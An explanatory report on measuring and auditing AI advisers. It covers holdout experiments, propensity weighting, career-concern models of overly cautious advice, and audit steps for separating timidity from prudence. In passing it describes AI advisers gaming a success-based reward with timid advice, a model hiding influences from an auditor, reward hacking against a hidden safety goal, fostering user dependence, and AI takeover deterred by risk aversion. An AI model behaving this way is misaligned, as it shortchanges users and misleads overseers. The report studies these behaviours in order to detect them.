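1. The adviser writes a recommendation for every user.
2. A random draw withholds the recommendation from some users, say one in ten, before they see it.
3. The evaluator records every user's total result over the same period.
4. The evaluator subtracts the average result of users who didn't receive their recommendation from the average of those who did.

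Because the draw is random, the groups differ on average only in whether they received the advice. The adviser wrote recommendations for everyone, so the evaluator can compare users who received a particular recommendation, such as to launch a product, with users for whom the same recommendation was written but withheld.

Total results matter in the third step. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026), a paper on advertising, explains that a holdout counts purchases wherever the seller books them, so an advertisement gets no credit for a sale that it only moved from one channel to another. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that experiments take engineering time and mean lost opportunities, and advertisers won't run one for every campaign. In an experiment on advice, the lost opportunities are good recommendations that some users miss.

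The evaluator should also check that the adviser can't affect the users in the holdout. If advised shops take customers from unadvised shops, the difference between the two groups overstates the value added. An adviser that works with the same users for years could raise its measured value by making them dependent on it, because they would do worse without its advice.

#### Weighting by the chance of receiving advice

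Sometimes an adviser gives a recommendation more often to some users than to others, which makes a plain comparison misleading. An evaluator who knows each user's probability of receiving the recommendation (the "propensity") can correct the comparison with inverse-propensity weighting.

Suppose an adviser tells 80% of busy shops to renegotiate a contract, but only 20% of quiet ones:

| Type of shop | Number of shops | Successes with advice | Successes without advice |
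|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100 | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Quiet | 100 | 10 of 20 | 24 of 80 |

The advice raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points for both types of shop, from 70% to 90% and from 30% to 50%. But 82% of the advised shops succeed, compared with 38% of the others, a difference of 44 points. More than half of that difference arises because the adviser mostly picked shops that were likely to succeed anyway.

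To correct this, the evaluator divides each advised success by the shop's probability of receiving the advice, and each unadvised success by its probability of not receiving it. The 72 busy successes with advice count as 72/0.8 = 90 and the 10 quiet ones as 10/0.2 = 50, which makes 140 out of 200 shops, or 0.70. The successes without advice count as 14/0.2 + 24/0.8 = 100 out of 200, or 0.50. The difference is 0.20, which is the correct value.

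For a single user with result Y and probability P of receiving the advice, the contribution to the estimate is

Y/P if the user received it, and −Y/(1 − P) if not.

This is the same correction that kept forecasts honest when the user chose options at random. It gives more weight to users who were unlikely to land in their group, so every user counts equally on average, both with advice and without it. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (Sato, Takemori and colleagues, 2020) uses this to prove that the estimate is right on average. The same formula estimates value if Y is the user's total result in dollars.

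Here too, probabilities close to 0 or 1 make the estimate noisy, because one heavily weighted success can dominate it. Evaluators usually limit the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. If P is exactly 0 or 1 for some users, the method can't estimate the effect on them, so an adviser that always gives the same recommendation needs a holdout.

Netflix uses this kind of weighting in production. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much viewing Netflix would lose if it removed a row of titles from the home page and the system put its next-best choice there. They restrict the probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and require at least 100 observations per row. Across 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows, the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects. Eleven experiments is a small sample, but few evaluators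 have checked their estimates against any experiments.

Guo and colleagues compare a recommendation with the next-best one, which can be a more useful baseline than no recommendation when an evaluator is choosing between two advisers. Recommending the launch adds $17,750 over making no recommendation, but only $10,750 over recommending the contract.

The method depends on correct probabilities, and evaluators who reconstruct them afterwards can easily get them wrong. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that routine practices, such as dividing a system into modules, can make an analysis ignore information that influenced the recommendations. It is safer to log each probability when the adviser makes the recommendation. A language model can phrase the same recommendation in many ways, so a practical approach is to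 have it list several options and let a separate program draw one with known probabilities.

### Value takes longer to measure

Results in dollars vary much more than results scored 0 or 1, so an evaluator needs more of them. Suppose the evaluator tries options B and C on n similar shops each and wants the true difference between their averages to be two standard errors, which means twice the typical chance error in the measured difference. If the results are independent, this requires

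n = 4 × (variance of B + variance of C) / (difference in averages)².

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely single results vary:

| Measure | Standard deviation for B | Standard deviation for C | Difference in averages | Trials of each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match reward | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 in favour of B | 8 |
| Value | $4,000 | $31,003 | $9,750 in favour of C | 42 |

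The match reward separates the options about five times as fast, but it picks the wrong one.

Measuring the value of rare, large gains takes far more trials. Suppose another option gains $1,775,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected value is $17,750, the same as the launch's, but distinguishing it from the contract's would take about 1,300 trials of each. Most small samples would contain no success, so the option would look worthless.

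Everything else that affects a user's total result adds noise too. If the shops' profits also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $50,000, comparing B with C takes about 250 trials of each instead of 42. Sato's 2021 paper describes the same problem in live tests of recommenders, where some users buy more than others. Sato suggests mixing recommendations from two systems in one list for the same user, then comparing the items that made the list with those left out. In simulations this needed fewer users than a conventional test, but it suits lists of products better than advice on a single decision.

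Capping large gains would reduce the noise, but a cap of $10,000 put the launch in last place. If a realistic simulation is available, running several options in it from the same starting point reduces noise without changing what the payment rewards. Otherwise the evaluator needs more data. That may be easy to collect for an AI adviser with a million users, but a consultant with ten clients a year will probably never have enough results to show how much value their advice adds.

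### Value that arrives late or goes unrecorded

If a product takes two years to sell, an evaluator who checks after one year sees the costs of the launch but few of its gains. The value reward therefore favours quick results, even if the payment is linear. Guo and colleagues list short time horizons as a common fault in recommender evaluations, because rewarding immediate reactions can discourage exploration and harm longer-term results.

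Delay can also spoil the comparison with a holdout. Spotify counts a play after a recommendation only if it happens within minutes or hours, but allows two days for users who didn't receive the recommendation. Vlontzos and colleagues therefore couldn't subtract one probability from the other. They instead showed a recommendation only when the probability of a play was high with it and low without it. An evaluator who wants to estimate value added has to use the same period for both groups.

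A human adviser can hold shares until the result is known. When training an AI adviser, the evaluator usually can't wait that long and has to base the reward on an estimate of the result. The estimate should come from a source the adviser can't influence, for the same reason that Liang and colleagues kept the chatbot's sales talk out of their simulated results.

Records may omit some of what advice is worth to the person who receives it. Suppose the launch would take up the owner's evenings for a year, and the owner would pay $12,000 to avoid that. The launch is then worth $5,750 to the owner, less than the contract, but an adviser whose pay depends on the profit in the shop's accounts still recommends it. Measuring what people do instead of what they earn doesn't solve this problem. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw precise conclusions about users' welfare from how much they watch,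 because people can watch more for different reasons.

An owner who can't put all their wishes into a formula can still use a value reward, because they only have to assign a value to the outcome that happens, not to every possible outcome beforehand. The adviser then has to predict how the owner will value each result, so it has a reason to ask about those evenings before it recommends anything.

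However, the adviser's recommendation can depend on the scale the owner uses. Suppose the owner rates results from 1 to 10 and gives a $60,000 gain a 10, a $10,000 gain a 9, a $1,000 saving a 6, no change a 5 and a $5,000 loss a 4. The contract's average rating is 8.2, the launch's is 6.1 and the present plan's is 6.0, so the adviser again recommends the contract. If the owner values money in proportion to the amount, the 10-point limit has kept the $60,000 gain from being rated highly enough. Asking how much money would be as good as each result avoids this limit, but the owner may find that question much harder to answer.

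## How a visible record of failures makes advisers cautious

Suppose the shop owner pays the adviser a fixed share of the gain or loss, so that both of them want the best option. The adviser may still keep quiet about the launch. If the owner tries it and loses $5,000, anyone who might hire the adviser next year can see the failure, but if the adviser never mentions it, nobody sees the $17,750 the owner could have expected to gain. An adviser who wants to keep clients or win promotion therefore has a reason to be cautious, even without a match reward.

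Economists call this motive a career concern. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) analyzes how it changes an adviser's recommendations and how an employer can respond.

### An adviser with a reputation to protect

In their model, an organisation considers projects that are equally likely to be good or bad. An adviser sees a private signal about each project and recommends either the project or a safe alternative worth nothing. The organisation has committed itself to following the advice. A good project gains it G and a bad one loses it L, so a project is worth trying if its chance of success is above

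L/(G + L).

The adviser bears a small share of the gains and losses, and if she cared only about that share, she would use the same threshold. But she also cares about her reputation, which is the probability outsiders give to her being highly able. Highly able advisers get more accurate signals, but at the start nobody, including the adviser herself, knows whether she is one. Outsiders see only whether she recommended the project and, if she did, whether it succeeded.

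Safe advice leaves an adviser's reputation unchanged, because in this model able and less able advisers give it equally often. A risky recommendation raises her reputation if the project succeeds and lowers it if the project fails. These changes cancel out on average for a typical risky recommendation, but one that only just passes her threshold lowers her reputation on average.

Lukyanov and colleagues' numerical illustration shows why. Each project gains or loses the organisation 10, so the efficient threshold is a 50% chance of success. The adviser's estimates are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, and her reputation starts at 0.50. If she recommends every project with at least a 50% chance, 62.5% of her recommendations succeed. Outsiders who know this raise her reputation to 0.56 after a success and lower it to 0.40 after a failure. A typical recommendation therefore leaves her with an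 expected reputation of

0.625 × 0.56 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.50,

which is where she started. A project with a 50% chance leaves her with

0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.48.

Outsiders can't see how confident the adviser was, so they judge her weakest recommendation as if it were a typical one. She expects making it to hurt her reputation, so she declines. She also declines slightly better projects, up to the point where her share of the expected gain makes up for the expected loss of reputation, which is at a 52.5% chance of success. Her cutoff on the private signal, which runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0.500 to 0.550.

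She now recommends 45% of projects when 50% are worth trying. The projects she leaves out are the least valuable of those worth trying, so the organisation gives up only about 1% of its expected gain. Lukyanov and colleagues chose these parameters to illustrate the theory, so the results aren't an estimate of how cautious real advisers are.

The adviser's share in the projects keeps her from becoming more and more cautious. If she cared only about her reputation, her weakest risky recommendation would lower it on average, whatever cutoff she used. Raising the cutoff wouldn't help, because outsiders would then expect her recommendations to succeed more often. She could end up recommending nothing risky.

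### Why protecting failure costs less than rewarding success

An organisation that wants bolder advice might offer a bonus for successful projects. Lukyanov and colleagues show that a payment after failure is cheaper.

Suppose an extra $100 on average would persuade the adviser to recommend a project with a 50% chance of success. The organisation could promise her $200 after either a success or a failure. But it has to make the same promise for all her risky recommendations, and 62.5% of those succeed. The success bonus therefore costs $125 per risky recommendation on average, while the failure payment costs $75. Much of the money spent on the success bonus is for projects so promising that she would have recommended them anyway.

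In the illustration, failure protection costs about 39% less than a success bonus that has the same effect. This result holds even if the adviser doesn't dislike risk, as long as her average recommendation is more likely to succeed than her weakest one. That is true whenever her confidence varies from project to project.

The payments for failure needed here are far too small to make the adviser prefer failure to success, which is what would lead her to recommend bad projects. On a scale where the whole range of reputation is worth 1, the best payment is 0.028, whereas a failed project directly reduces her payoff by 0.40 and loses her some reputation as well. The theory does require her own gain from success to be large enough that she always prefers a successful project to playing safe, whatever outsiders conclude about her. Otherwise, she might recommend projects because she expects them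 to fail.

An employer can protect an adviser against failure without using cash. It could promise not to dismiss her or reduce her responsibilities after a failure, or it could judge each decision by whether it was defensible when she made it. If rules limit how much protection the employer can offer, the cheapest plan is to offer the maximum and add a bonus for success. If rules forbid protection altogether, making the adviser less cautious may cost more than it is worth. Two organisations with equally able advisers can therefore get different advice because only one can protect its advisers when they fail.

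The cost advantage can disappear if the employer is free to change the adviser's basic salary. An adviser who expects more from bonuses will accept a lower salary, so the two schemes may cost the same in total.

### Why some caution is worth keeping

Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that the organisation should never remove all of the extra caution. The table applies their formulas to the illustration, with costs averaged over all the projects that the adviser considers:

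| | No protection | Best protection | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal cutoff | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| Lowest chance of success she will recommend | 52.5% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Expected gain given up | 0.0126 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Expected payments after failure | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0075 |
| Total cost | 0.0126 | 0.0063 | 0.0075 |

A project with a 50% chance of success is worth nothing on average, and one with a 50.1% chance is worth almost nothing, so the organisation loses very little if the adviser declines such projects. To persuade her to recommend them, it would have to pay more after every failure, including the failures of much better projects. Removing the last of her excess caution therefore always costs more than it gains. An evaluator who finds an adviser slightly too cautious still has to decide whether correcting this is worth the expense.

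An organisation can also have someone review risky recommendations and veto some of the bad ones. If outsiders see the veto, it damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failure would, because both reveal that she recommended a bad project. If the review is confidential, outsiders can't tell a veto from safe advice, so the review partly protects her reputation and the organisation can pay her less.

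Secrecy has this advantage only when review is weak. At the best cutoff in the illustration, a confidential reviewer removes the need for any payment by catching 5% of bad projects, and an open reviewer does so by catching 7%. A stronger reviewer would make the adviser too bold, because she would escape the consequences of too many of her mistakes.

### Do trusted advisers become more cautious?

Senior advisers have a reputation for playing safe. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, set out conditions under which this would be true. In their model, an adviser recommends a risky option if its chance of success is above

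loss / (loss + gain + bonus).

Here "loss" is how much a failure lowers the adviser's reputation, "gain" is how much a success raises it, and the bonus is any separate payment for success. The threshold rises with reputation if the loss grows enough relative to the gain.

For example, suppose that 70% of the risky recommendations made by able advisers succeed, and 50% of those made by others. The last column adds a bonus worth as much to the adviser as a 0.10 rise in reputation:

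| Starting reputation | After a success | After a failure | Threshold without a bonus | Threshold with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 60% | 41% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 68% | 31% |

Without a bonus, the trusted adviser is more cautious than the less trusted one. Outsiders expect 68% of her risky recommendations to succeed, so recommending anything with a lower chance of success hurts her reputation on average. With the bonus, she is bolder than the less trusted adviser, because one result hardly changes her reputation and the bonus matters more. Whether trust makes an adviser cautious therefore depends on how much she cares about things other than her record.

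Lukyanov and Vlasova try to derive their condition from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In their derivation, the higher an adviser's reputation before a failure, the lower it is afterward. Bayes' rule implies the opposite, as the third column shows, so the condition is best treated as an assumption. They also give a counterexample in which success adds more to a high reputation than to a low one and trusted advisers take more risk.

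Another proposed reason for caution among highly trusted advisers is that organisations act on their risky advice more often, which exposes more of their failures. But the probability of approval cancels out in the accompanying formula, because a rejected recommendation leaves the adviser's reputation unchanged. A stricter committee lets fewer risky projects go ahead but doesn't change what the adviser recommends.

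A longer career can also encourage risk. Lukyanov and Vlasova simulated advisers who make two recommendations and compared them with advisers who make only one. Those with a starting reputation of 0.2 took more risks when they had two recommendations to make, those at 0.5 behaved about the same, and those at 0.8 were more cautious. An adviser with little reputation has more reason to take a risk early, because a success also helps her later.

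Advisers who know their own ability can take too many risks rather than too few, according to Chen's *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (2015), cited by Lukyanov and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that advisers who are confident in their ability take more risks, so caution starts to suggest low ability.

### Leaving out the part that could be wrong

An adviser can also protect her reputation by leaving out useful detail. She could tell the shop owner "launch the product", or "launch it only if you get 200 advance orders". The second is more useful if she knows which signs predict success, but it also tests whether she knows them.

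*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models the choice between simple and conditional advice. In the model, simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so its success or failure is no evidence of the adviser's competence. If conditional advice is right 70% of the time when the adviser is competent and 50% when not, and half of all advisers are competent, then it is right 60% of the time overall.

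Now suppose the user renews the adviser's contract as long as her reputation hasn't fallen. Adding the condition makes her advice 10 percentage points more likely to be right, but lowers her chance of renewal by 40 points, from 100% to 60%. She therefore leaves the condition out if she values renewal more than a quarter as much as being right.

The user can remove this incentive by guaranteeing renewal or ruling it out. Davies also shows that the adviser always includes the condition if the value of her reputation rises at a constant or increasing rate with her perceived competence. She hides the condition only if a better reputation brings sufficiently diminishing returns, or if a threshold for renewal makes the risk too great.

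### Surgeons with published death rates

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and later published rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than any database records.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using records of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The share of bypass surgery patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, so the policy worked when judged by the published record.

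But the mix of patients had changed. Spending on their hospital care in the year before surgery, which Dranove and colleagues used as a measure of illness, fell by about 4–5% relative to other states. In an earlier survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

To avoid this selection, Dranove and colleagues studied all 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. Bypass surgery became more common after the report cards, but only among healthier patients, for whom the benefits were small. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one analysis and did not change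 significantly in another.

Sicker patients also received fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, although the report cards didn't cover that procedure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more careful about invasive treatment in general. One benefit was that severely ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them.

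This is strong evidence that a published record can improve while the people it is meant to protect do worse. It is weaker evidence about advice, because surgeons carry out the treatment themselves and can turn patients away, much as an adviser might advise only on easy cases. The study also covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run effects could be positive if weaker surgeons leave the field or others improve their skills.

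One suggestion is to report results for everyone with an illness, not only for those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin did this, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that hospitals there changed whom they treated. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points in those states. This was a secondary check, and the two states used less detailed medical data, so it offers only modest support. The equivalent for advice would be a record that includes every user who asked, whatever the adviser recommended.

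### Scientists with room to fail

If fear of failure makes people cautious, tolerance of failure should make them bolder. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared two ways of funding US biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerates early failure and gives scientists freedom to experiment. Grants from the National Institutes of Health have shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance, and they are hard to renew if a project fails.

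According to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the study tracked the work of 73 scientists through 2006, all of whom the institute began funding between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues weighted a comparison group to resemble these scientists and compared how the two groups' output changed over time. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

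The difference can't be credited to tolerance of failure alone, because the institute's scientists also had more freedom and longer time horizons. The institute may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do unusually good work, and weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the data. These scientists also chose projects for themselves, so the study doesn't show that an adviser with the same protection would recommend bolder projects to someone else.

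### Managers who cover themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager chooses an option that offers more personal protection over the one that is best for the organisation. The managers reported that, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported five or more.

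Managers whose teams treated failure as something to learn from, instead of looking for someone to blame, reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). The survey can't show that blame caused the difference, because each manager reported on both the team and the decisions. Managers may also have made more defensive decisions than they reported, since people may not like to admit to them.

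The managers' examples also suggest that a record of failures is only part of the problem. Managers were avoiding conflict in 35% of them and giving in to superiors in another 19%. One manager kept a senior colleague in his role, despite expecting this to harm the service, because moving him would have meant a confrontation.

A later experiment provides some causal evidence. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in one large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined an inauthentic leader with a team in which it felt unsafe to speak up or make mistakes. An authentic leader made up for the unsafe team. Choices in a scenario may differ from choices at work. The paper also puts the organisation's missed opportunities at 10.8% of annual revenue, which it calls a first estimate.

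Defensive behaviour can also mean doing more. In their earlier paper, Artinger and colleagues cite a survey by Studdert and colleagues in which 93% of US doctors reported practising some defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans or surgery. Doctors may be sued for missing a disease, but rarely for ordering an unnecessary scan. The heart surgeons had the opposite incentive, because only operating could damage their record. To predict whether an adviser will do too much or too little, an evaluator should ask which mistakes other people will see.

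### What carries over to AI advisers

None of these studies tested AI systems, so applying them to AI is inference.

Developers and customers also choose AI advisers by their records. A developer may test several versions and release the one with the best results, and a customer may cancel a product after a conspicuous failure. This can favour cautious advisers even if no AI system cares about its own future. Suppose two versions of an adviser estimate chances of success equally well and each considers 100 projects like those in the illustration, with a gain or loss of 10. They differ only in the chance of success at which they recommend a project:

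| Threshold | Projects recommended | Expected failures | Success rate | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 18.75 | 62.5% | 125 |
| 70% | 10 | 2.75 | 72.5% | 45 |

A developer who counts failures or compares success rates would keep the second version, although the first is worth nearly three times as much.

Promises of protection probably won't correct this. A human adviser becomes bolder because she expects to need the protection, but an AI adviser that doesn't value being kept has no reason to respond. The developer has to change how it selects versions, for example by not counting a failure against a version if the recommendation was reasonable when the adviser made it. (A language model might also have learned cautious habits from text by professionals who were guarding their reputations. If so, better selection would help only if some versions had fewer of these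 habits.)

During training, the closest equivalent to failure protection is a higher reward after a failed recommendation. The argument that failure protection is cheaper than a success bonus doesn't apply here, because a training reward is only a number and the developer can raise it without spending money. For the same reason, the developer needn't settle for partly correcting the adviser's caution. However, success must still earn more than failure, or training would give the adviser no reason to avoid bad projects.

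A developer can also run the same version of an AI adviser on thousands of cases, and so learn much more about it than an employer can learn about a person. In Lukyanov and colleagues' model, the expected loss of reputation shrinks to zero as outsiders become certain of the adviser's ability, because one more failure then barely changes their opinion. Thorough testing should therefore weaken the pressure towards caution, as long as the people who choose the adviser give more weight to the tests than to the latest failure.

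The career models fit the company that sells an AI adviser better than they fit the AI, because the company values its reputation, expects to lose customers after visible failures and can decide how bold to make its product. A customer who wants bolder advice could promise not to cancel the contract over a reasonable recommendation that fails. If the company also has a stake in the customer's success, this promise should, in theory, cost the customer less than a success bonus with the same effect.

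## How to tell timid advice from prudent advice

An adviser accused of timidity can reply that cautious advice is often right. The examples so far have mostly ranked the shop owner's options by how much money they make on average. That suits an owner who can easily absorb a $5,000 loss, but an owner with little in reserve may do better with a smaller, safer gain.

Economists often describe such an owner with logarithmic utility, which measures how good a result is by the logarithm of the owner's total wealth. Each extra dollar then matters less as wealth grows. If the owner starts with wealth w, the expected utility of the launch is

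0.35 × log(w + 60,000) + 0.65 × log(w − 5,000).

The table gives this figure for each option at two levels of wealth, along with the certain gain that the owner would find equally good:

| Option | Expected log wealth, starting with $20,000 | Equally good certain gain | Expected log wealth, starting with $100,000 | Equally good certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | 9.951 | $980 | 11.523 | $980 |
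| B: renegotiate a contract | 10.228 | $7,660 | 11.589 | $7,920 |
| C: launch a product | 10.202 | $6,950 | 11.644 | $14,020 |

The contract is best for the poorer owner and the launch is best for the richer one. The best choice changes from the contract to the launch when an owner's wealth reaches just under $23,000. A prudent adviser would therefore give the two owners different advice. It wouldn't tell either of them to keep the present plan, which is better than the contract only for an owner with less than four cents.

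An adviser trained on a match reward recommends the present plan to both owners, because that plan earns a reward of 0.98 whatever the owner's wealth. To tell prudence from timidity, an auditor has to find out whether the adviser's caution depends on the user's situation or on the adviser's reward. One recommendation is seldom enough to show this. For example, if the present plan weren't available, a prudent adviser and a timid one would both recommend the contract to the poorer owner.

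### Whose aversion to risk?

Some people want AI systems to be cautious for a different reason, which is safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to be risk-averse about their own resources, so that they would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend might try to seize control. If it were indifferent to risk, it would give up a 50% chance of controlling everything only for an enormous payment, but a sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept much less.

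Forethought recommends a utility function of the form

1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, the certain $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316. Such an AI would also prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394 to a 50% chance of a successful takeover.

An AI that is risk-averse about its own money need not give cautious advice. Forethought argues that a suitable payment can make it act as if it were indifferent to risk with the user's money. Employers already do something similar with hedge fund traders.

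Paying an adviser a share of the owner's gain or loss can still produce timid advice if the share is too large. Suppose an AI adviser with α = 0.01 really values its pay and receives 1% of the shop owner's gain or loss. The launch would then bring it $600 or cost it $50. Its expected utility is 0.51 for recommending the contract, 0.09 for the present plan and −0.07 for the launch, so it recommends the contract even to an owner with plenty of money. If its share is only 0.01%, the sums are too small for its risk aversion to matter, and it recommends the launch, which has an expected utility of 0.017, compared with 0.008 for the contract.

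The random target described earlier would also work. The adviser gets either a fixed sum or nothing, so it does best by maximising its chance of payment, however risk-averse it is. That chance is highest when the owner's average result is highest.

Forethought acknowledges that an AI trained to avoid risk with its own money might take on the character of people who do the same, and those people may be timid or unambitious in general. It recommends experiments to test whether this happens. If it does, an adviser could become timid even if it is never rewarded for successful recommendations.

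A developer also has to decide whose attitude to risk the advice should follow. The 2024 paper *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* contrasts AI agents that copy their users' attitudes with agents whose attitudes developers set or tightly limit to achieve particular outcomes. An auditor should ask which design the developer intended before treating caution as a fault.

### Step 1: log what the adviser left out

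The audit starts with a log that should list, for each user, the options the adviser considered, its stated probability of success for each, and the result that would count as success. The log should also include every case in which the adviser recommended nothing.

Suppose the log covers 200 owners with $100,000 each, and the adviser gave the launch a 35% chance of success every time but always recommended the present plan. It passed over the best option by its own figures, so the owners' risk can't explain its caution. If it had instead stated a 9% chance for both the launch and the contract, the present plan would be the best option by those figures, but they might be false, so the auditor would need independent estimates.

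Targets that fall over time suggest that the adviser is making success easier. Silence is harder to interpret, because an adviser that mostly says nothing to users with difficult problems may be protecting its success rate, or those users may have no option worth trying. An independent review of a sample of cases in which the adviser gave no advice can help distinguish between these explanations.

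The log can mislead because the adviser writes much of it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem. A model reports how much each part of a question influenced its answer. An evaluator with a limited budget then changes some parts to see whether the answer changes. If the evaluator mainly checks the parts that the model called important, the model can avoid scrutiny of a part by calling it unimportant.

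A simulated agent that maximised its expected score hid 36.9% of the influences under this rule. When the evaluator spread 10% of the budget over all the parts regardless of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. An auditor of advice should likewise pick some rejected options at random and have someone else estimate their prospects, because an adviser could otherwise hide the launch by describing it as hopeless.

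### Step 2: plot success against value

The auditor can next plot the success rate of each version of the adviser, or each stage of its training, against the average value of its results. All the versions should advise the same users. If success and value rise together, the adviser is improving. If success keeps rising while value falls, the adviser is probably moving towards confirmable advice.

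*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) made this kind of comparison using text versions of small puzzles designed to test AI safety. Models scored well on the visible reward but poorly on a hidden safety goal. Further training on the visible reward widened the gap in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models weren't giving advice, but the result is a good reason to keep a measure of value that the training doesn't use.

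Plotting value in dollars can make a prudent adviser look timid. Suppose an adviser stops recommending the launch to owners with $20,000 and recommends the contract instead. The adviser's success rate rises from 0.35 to 0.80 and the average gain falls from $17,750 to $8,000. This pattern suggests timidity, even though the new advice is better for these owners. The auditor should convert each result into the user's own utility before plotting it, or at least plot rich and poor users separately.

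A small sample can be just as misleading. If an adviser correctly recommends the launch to five rich owners, there is a 12% chance that all five launches will fail.

The results may also show little about the advice if users don't follow it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. If value doesn't change after an adviser becomes bolder, users may be ignoring the advice. The auditor should record what each user did, and can use a randomised holdout to test whether the advice changed anything.

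### Step 3: offer menus with a known best choice

With real users, nobody knows for certain which option was best. In a test, the auditor can write the menu, state every gain, loss and probability, and calculate the answer. Raising the launch's chance of success little by little then shows when the adviser starts to prefer it to the contract:

| What the adviser maximises | Lowest chance of success at which the launch wins |
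|---|---|
| The owner's average money | 20% |
| Log utility for an owner with $100,000 | 24% |
| Log utility for an owner with $20,000 | 37% |
| Log utility for an owner with $6,000 | 61% |
| Match reward | 80% |

The switching point, the chance of success at which an adviser starts recommending the launch, is more informative than a single choice. Even an owner who would have only $1,000 left after a failed launch should accept a 61% chance of success. An adviser that requires 80% for every owner is acting as though only the chance of success mattered.

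The safe option should be the best one on some of the test's menus. Otherwise, an adviser that always picks the risky option would pass, and the auditor would mistake its recklessness for good judgment.

#### How the wording changes the answer

Zhang, Cui and colleagues show in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) how easily wording can distort such a test. They wrote 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights, and presented each at four probabilities in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. For example, one wording might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and another a 40% chance of not achieving it.

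Across seven language models, the recommendation changed between these two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Of those changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain" rather than between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure.

An auditor who describes every option by its chance of failure could therefore make an adviser look more timid than it is. In a further test, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. The experiment varied only the wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a success reward. But the same model became more or less cautious with no change of reward, so a cautious answer alone is poor evidence that a reward caused it.

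The setting can matter even more than the wording. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested whether four models would point out that correlation doesn't establish causation. They did so in 91.7–100% of answers to academic questions, but in only 6.7–18.3% of answers giving practical advice. Asking them to correct themselves restored the caution in 71.4–100% of cases. An adviser may therefore seem more careful when a test menu looks like an exam question than it would be with its users, so some test menus should look like ordinary requests for help.

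#### Options that the adviser never proposes

A menu also doesn't show whether an adviser is timid in coming up with options. An adviser might choose well between the contract and the launch when given both, but never think of the launch when an owner asks an open question. Studies of AI systems that propose research give some idea of how far such systems explore.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. They turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar ideas were close together. The average distance between AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, against 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to their source papers (0.322) than later human papers citing those sources were (0.410).

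The AI systems stayed close to existing work although their instructions asked for novelty. This doesn't show that a success reward made them timid, because Tang and Yang didn't vary any reward. Changing the framework alone changed the average distance from the starting papers, which ranged from 0.265 with a single prompt to 0.382 when several agents discussed proposals. This range is wider than the overall gap between AI and human work. A nearby idea also isn't necessarily safe, since a small change to an experiment can fail too.

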